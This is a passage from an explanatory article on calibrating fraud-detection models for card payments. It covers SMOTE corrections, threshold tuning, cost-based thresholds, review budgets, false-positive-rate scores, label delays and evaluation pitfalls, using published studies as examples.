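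Liu's proposed explanation is that SMOTE changes more than the base rate. The synthetic cases differ from real positive ones, so SMOTE also changes the distribution of inputs within the positive class, which the formula assumes stays the same. Another result is consistent with this. SMOTE had raised the calibration error of gradient boosting only from 0.082 to 0.089, so the models had not simply adopted a 50% base rate. Correcting as if they had would push many probabilities too low.

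### Tuning a single threshold

Developers can also move the decision threshold without changing the training data. Musayev tested this on the card dataset, choosing each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data and then measuring F1 on separate test data. A random forest had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5, and tuning lowered it by 0.002.

The tuned thresholds also give a rough check on the probabilities. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest achievable F1.

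| Model | F1 after tuning | Half of F1 | Average tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.859 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting with SMOTE | 0.842 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The random forest's threshold is close to the theoretical value, so its probabilities near that threshold may be about right. When gradient boosting predicted a 98% probability of fraud after SMOTE, the actual risk seems to have been roughly 42%. Logistic regression seems to have underestimated risk near its threshold. The comparison is approximate because each validation set contained about 79 frauds and the chosen thresholds varied.

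Musayev then repeated the test on 45 other tasks, in which the share of positive cases ranged from 1 in 2.5 to 1 in 179. Tuning raised the random forest's F1 by an average of 0.101, more than for any other type of model, so the result on the card dataset did not generalise. The size of the gain may not generalise to fraud, since 30 of the tasks were synthetic and the other 15 came from only three sources. Across all models, tuning alone raised F1 by an average of 0.059 and tuning with SMOTE raised it by 0.076, so most of the combined gain did not require SMOTE's synthetic cases.

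Calibration error was almost uncorrelated (−0.09) with how much a model's F1 improved when its threshold was tuned. This is less surprising than Musayev suggests, because tuning can help even a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's highest possible F1 is 0.4, its best threshold for F1 is 0.2, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 helps even though the probabilities were already correct. Expected calibration error also averages over all payments, while F1 depends mainly on the few with high scores.

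### Thresholds that depend on the amount

F1 counts a missed fraud of €20 and one of €2,000 as equal errors. In *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013) instead measure errors by their financial cost. They assume that investigating a payment costs a fixed sum C, mainly for analysing it and contacting the cardholder, whether or not it is fraudulent. Letting a payment through costs nothing if it is genuine and its full amount A if it is fraudulent.

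With a fraud probability p, investigating has a cost of C and letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × A. Investigating is therefore cheaper when

p > C / A

This agrees with the general cost threshold. A false positive costs an extra C, and a missed fraud costs an extra A − C because the company would have paid C to catch it. These two extra costs add up to A.

The payments in this table come from a later tutorial by Correa Bahnsen, which sets the review cost at 10:

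| Amount | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 18.89 | 0.53 |
| 26.06 | 0.38 |
| 1,563.82 | 0.0064 |

A payment of less than 10 is never worth investigating under this rule, even if it is certainly fraudulent.

Each payment has its own threshold, and these thresholds run from below 1% to almost 100%, so calibration matters across the whole range of probabilities. The earlier suggestion that calibration near the threshold may be enough therefore does not narrow the range here. Very low thresholds also matter in practice, so the weight log-loss gives them is more appropriate for fraud than for ovarian surgery.

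Applying this rule to uncorrected probabilities from a model trained on balanced data would waste money on reviews. Suppose a payment of 100 has a true fraud probability of 0.1%, so its expected loss is 0.10. A model trained on the card dataset after 1-to-1 balancing would output 37%, which is above the 10% threshold, and the company would spend 10 on a review to prevent that loss of 0.10.

### Savings from corrected probabilities

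Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested the amount-dependent rule on 750,000 payments from a large European card processing company, 0.47% of them fraudulent. They trained models on payments from January to October 2012 and tested them on 125,000 payments from November and December. About 600 of the test payments were fraudulent. These were worth €148,562, which is the cost if no model is used. The models in the table were trained on data with equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, and the review cost was set at €2.50.

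| Rule | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | €59,157 | €57,726 | €47,669 |
| One threshold, tuned to minimise cost | €87,127 | €57,888 | €45,504 |
| Threshold by amount, uncorrected probabilities | €45,472 | €56,176 | €58,165 |
| Threshold by amount, corrected probabilities | €48,915 | €56,551 | €36,634 |

The random forest with corrected probabilities had the lowest cost, 23% less than the same forest at a threshold of 0.5 and 75% less than using no model. Without the correction, the amount-dependent rule raised the forest's cost by more than €10,000. With the correction, the rule's recall was almost 25% lower than that of the single tuned threshold, but it saved €8,870 more because it concentrated on large frauds. The forest with corrected probabilities was also the cheapest at review costs of €1 and €5.

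The correction did not help the other two models. A fully grown decision tree mostly predicts probabilities of 0 or 1, and multiplying their odds by a constant does not change them. The logistic regression may not have been calibrated on its balanced training data, in which case the formula would correct for the base rate but leave other errors. Tuning a single threshold to minimize cost also worked badly for logistic regression, which Correa Bahnsen and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

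Choosing the model with the highest F1, which was trained on data with 5% frauds, would have saved almost nothing compared with having no model. A later paper, *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (2014), found that training on the full dataset gave significantly better results than undersampling when decisions minimised expected cost. Calibrating the probabilities reduced losses further, and the card company was incorporating the method into its system.

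These savings depend on a simple account of costs. The review cost leaves out the annoyance of a customer whose genuine payment raises an alarm. The rule also counts only the current payment, although a company that discovers a stolen card can block it and prevent further frauds. If blocking a card saved another 200 on average, the threshold for the payment of 18.89 would fall from 0.53 to 10/218.89, or 0.046. The ranking of the rules also comes from one test period with only about 600 frauds, so a few large ones may have affected it.

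### Reviewing a fixed number of alerts

Many fraud teams cannot investigate every payment that would be worth the cost. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018) assume, in agreement with their industrial partner, that investigators can check up to 100 cards a day. If investigators check the cards with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters. Correcting the scores for undersampling would not change which cards they check, because the correction keeps the scores in the same order.

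They therefore recommend measuring the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent ones, this share is 0.4. When fewer than 100 cards are fraudulent that day, even a perfect model cannot reach 1, so the researchers divide the share by its highest possible value. With 50 fraudulent cards in total, that value is 0.5 and the result is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They criticise AUC because it ignores the limit on alerts, and cost-based methods because these can produce many false alarms, which may lead investigators to ignore alerts.

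The correction does matter if the team ranks payments by expected loss. Without it, a team using a model trained on the balanced card dataset would rank a payment of 2,000 with a 1% probability of fraud above one of 100 with a 50% probability, although the larger payment has an expected loss of only 20, compared with 50 for the smaller one.

### Scores tied to false-positive rates

A company that retrains its model often may find that a score of 0.8 flags 50 payments a day with one version and 500 with the next. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, addresses this by giving scores a fixed meaning other than a probability. In this method, developed at Cisco, each score corresponds to a false-positive rate, the share of genuine cases that score at least as high:

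| Score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% |

The procedure sorts a model's raw outputs for held-out genuine payments and, for each chosen share of those payments, finds the output that this share exceeds. It maps each of these outputs to the fixed score for that share and interpolates between the points. A developer repeats the procedure after each retraining, so a rule that blocks payments scoring above 0.5 should still stop about 1 in 1,000 genuine ones. The method needs no examples of fraud, which is useful because genuine payments are plentiful and fraudsters change their behaviour more quickly than customers.

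Berlin tested this with a logistic regression on the card dataset, using 59,706 genuine payments to set the scores and another 139,315 to check them. At a target of 0.1%, the observed false-positive rate was 0.1005%, and the model caught 83% of the frauds. At a target of 0.01%, the observed rate was 0.0093%, but this was based on only 13 false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 25% of its value takes about 64,000 genuine payments, and estimating a rate of 0.001% to within 50% takes 1.6 million. The test used one model and random splits of one dataset, so it did not check whether the rates stay stable after retraining or as customers' habits change.

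A score of 0.5 does not indicate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. In Berlin's test, a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 200 frauds and 140 genuine payments, so about 59% of the flagged payments would be frauds. If frauds became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the same threshold would flag about 20 frauds and 140 genuine payments, so only about 12% of the flagged payments would be frauds. The number of false alarms would still be predictable, which helps in planning staff time. But the amount-dependent rule needs a probability, so a company that uses both approaches has to keep two outputs.

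### Delayed and missing fraud labels

Checking any of these methods requires knowing which payments were fraudulent. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' 2018 paper, investigators soon label the few payments they check, and cardholders report other frauds later, when they read their statements. If nobody has disputed a payment after a set period, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine.

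Evaluating a model too early makes its probabilities look too high. Suppose it correctly gives 1,000 payments a 20% probability of fraud, but cardholders have reported only 100 of the 200 frauds so far. The observed frequency is then 10%, and an analyst who recalibrated the model on these labels would halve probabilities that were correct. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a similar problem with measuring precision. It describes 20 accounts that a platform had banned, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. Many of the bans came under later fraud cases, so an account missing from the list of known fraudsters could still have been fraudulent when the detection method flagged it.

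Some frauds are never discovered. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that each fraud has the same probability η of going unrecorded, and that no genuine case is recorded as fraud. A case with a true fraud probability p is then recorded as fraud with probability (1 − η)p. If one fraud in five goes unrecorded, a true probability of 10% appears as 8%. As with the wrong labels discussed earlier, log-loss then favours a model that predicts 8%, even though it underestimates every risk by a fifth. The same labels would also fit a true probability of 8% with no missing frauds, so telling the two situations apart requires further assumptions.

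The gap may vary with the payment amount. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues consider their labels very accurate but acknowledge that inattentive cardholders may overlook small frauds. A model trained on such labels would underestimate risk mainly for small payments, and a single correction factor would not fix this. Missing labels also affect Berlin's method. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, only about six of the 59,706 payments lie above the threshold, so six undetected frauds with high scores could move it substantially.

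A company never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. If it blocks every payment with a predicted fraud probability above 20%, it has no outcomes to check those predictions against. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in lending. Lenders know whether accepted applicants repaid their loans but not whether rejected applicants would have, which biases both the training and the evaluation of credit models.

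A company can fill this gap by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. If it approves 1 in 100, each of those payments counts as 100 in a calibration plot. The company has to accept the resulting fraud losses, and the estimates are noisy if it approves few payments. Reviewing a payment instead of blocking it avoids this trade-off, because the investigator can ask the cardholder whether they made it.

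### Changing fraud tactics

Fraudsters look for payments that escape detection. Under the amount-dependent rule with a review cost of 10, a thief could make ten payments of 9, none of which would be worth reviewing. Applying the rule to each card's recent total would prevent this. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues gave their models some of this information by adding 260 inputs that summarise a customer's recent spending, such as the number of online payments in the same country in the past six hours.

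The base-rate correction can also become invalid when fraudsters change tactics, for example by imitating ordinary customers, or when customers' own habits change, as they do during holidays.

A test should use payments made after those in the training data, as Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' test did. Musayev split the card dataset randomly, so models could learn from payments made after the ones they had to predict, which he lists as a limitation. Published F1 values on that dataset range from about 0.70 to above 0.98, and according to recent methodological work that Musayev cites, much of the spread is due to faulty evaluation. Besides random splits, the faults include choosing the threshold on the test data and letting information from the test data leak into training. He also cites a demonstration in which deliberate leakage gave a minimal neural network a recall of 99.9%.

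Testing a model on last week's payments shows how it handles current tactics, but cardholders have not yet reported many of the frauds. Payments from two months ago have more complete labels, but the tactics may be out of date. To use both kinds of data, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018) train one model on investigators' recent findings and another on older payments with complete labels, then average their outputs. The average is not a calibrated probability, because the recent findings come mainly from high-risk cards and both models are trained on balanced samples. It can be used to rank the 100 cards to check each day, but using it in the amount-dependent rule would require recalibrating it on payments old enough to have reliable labels.
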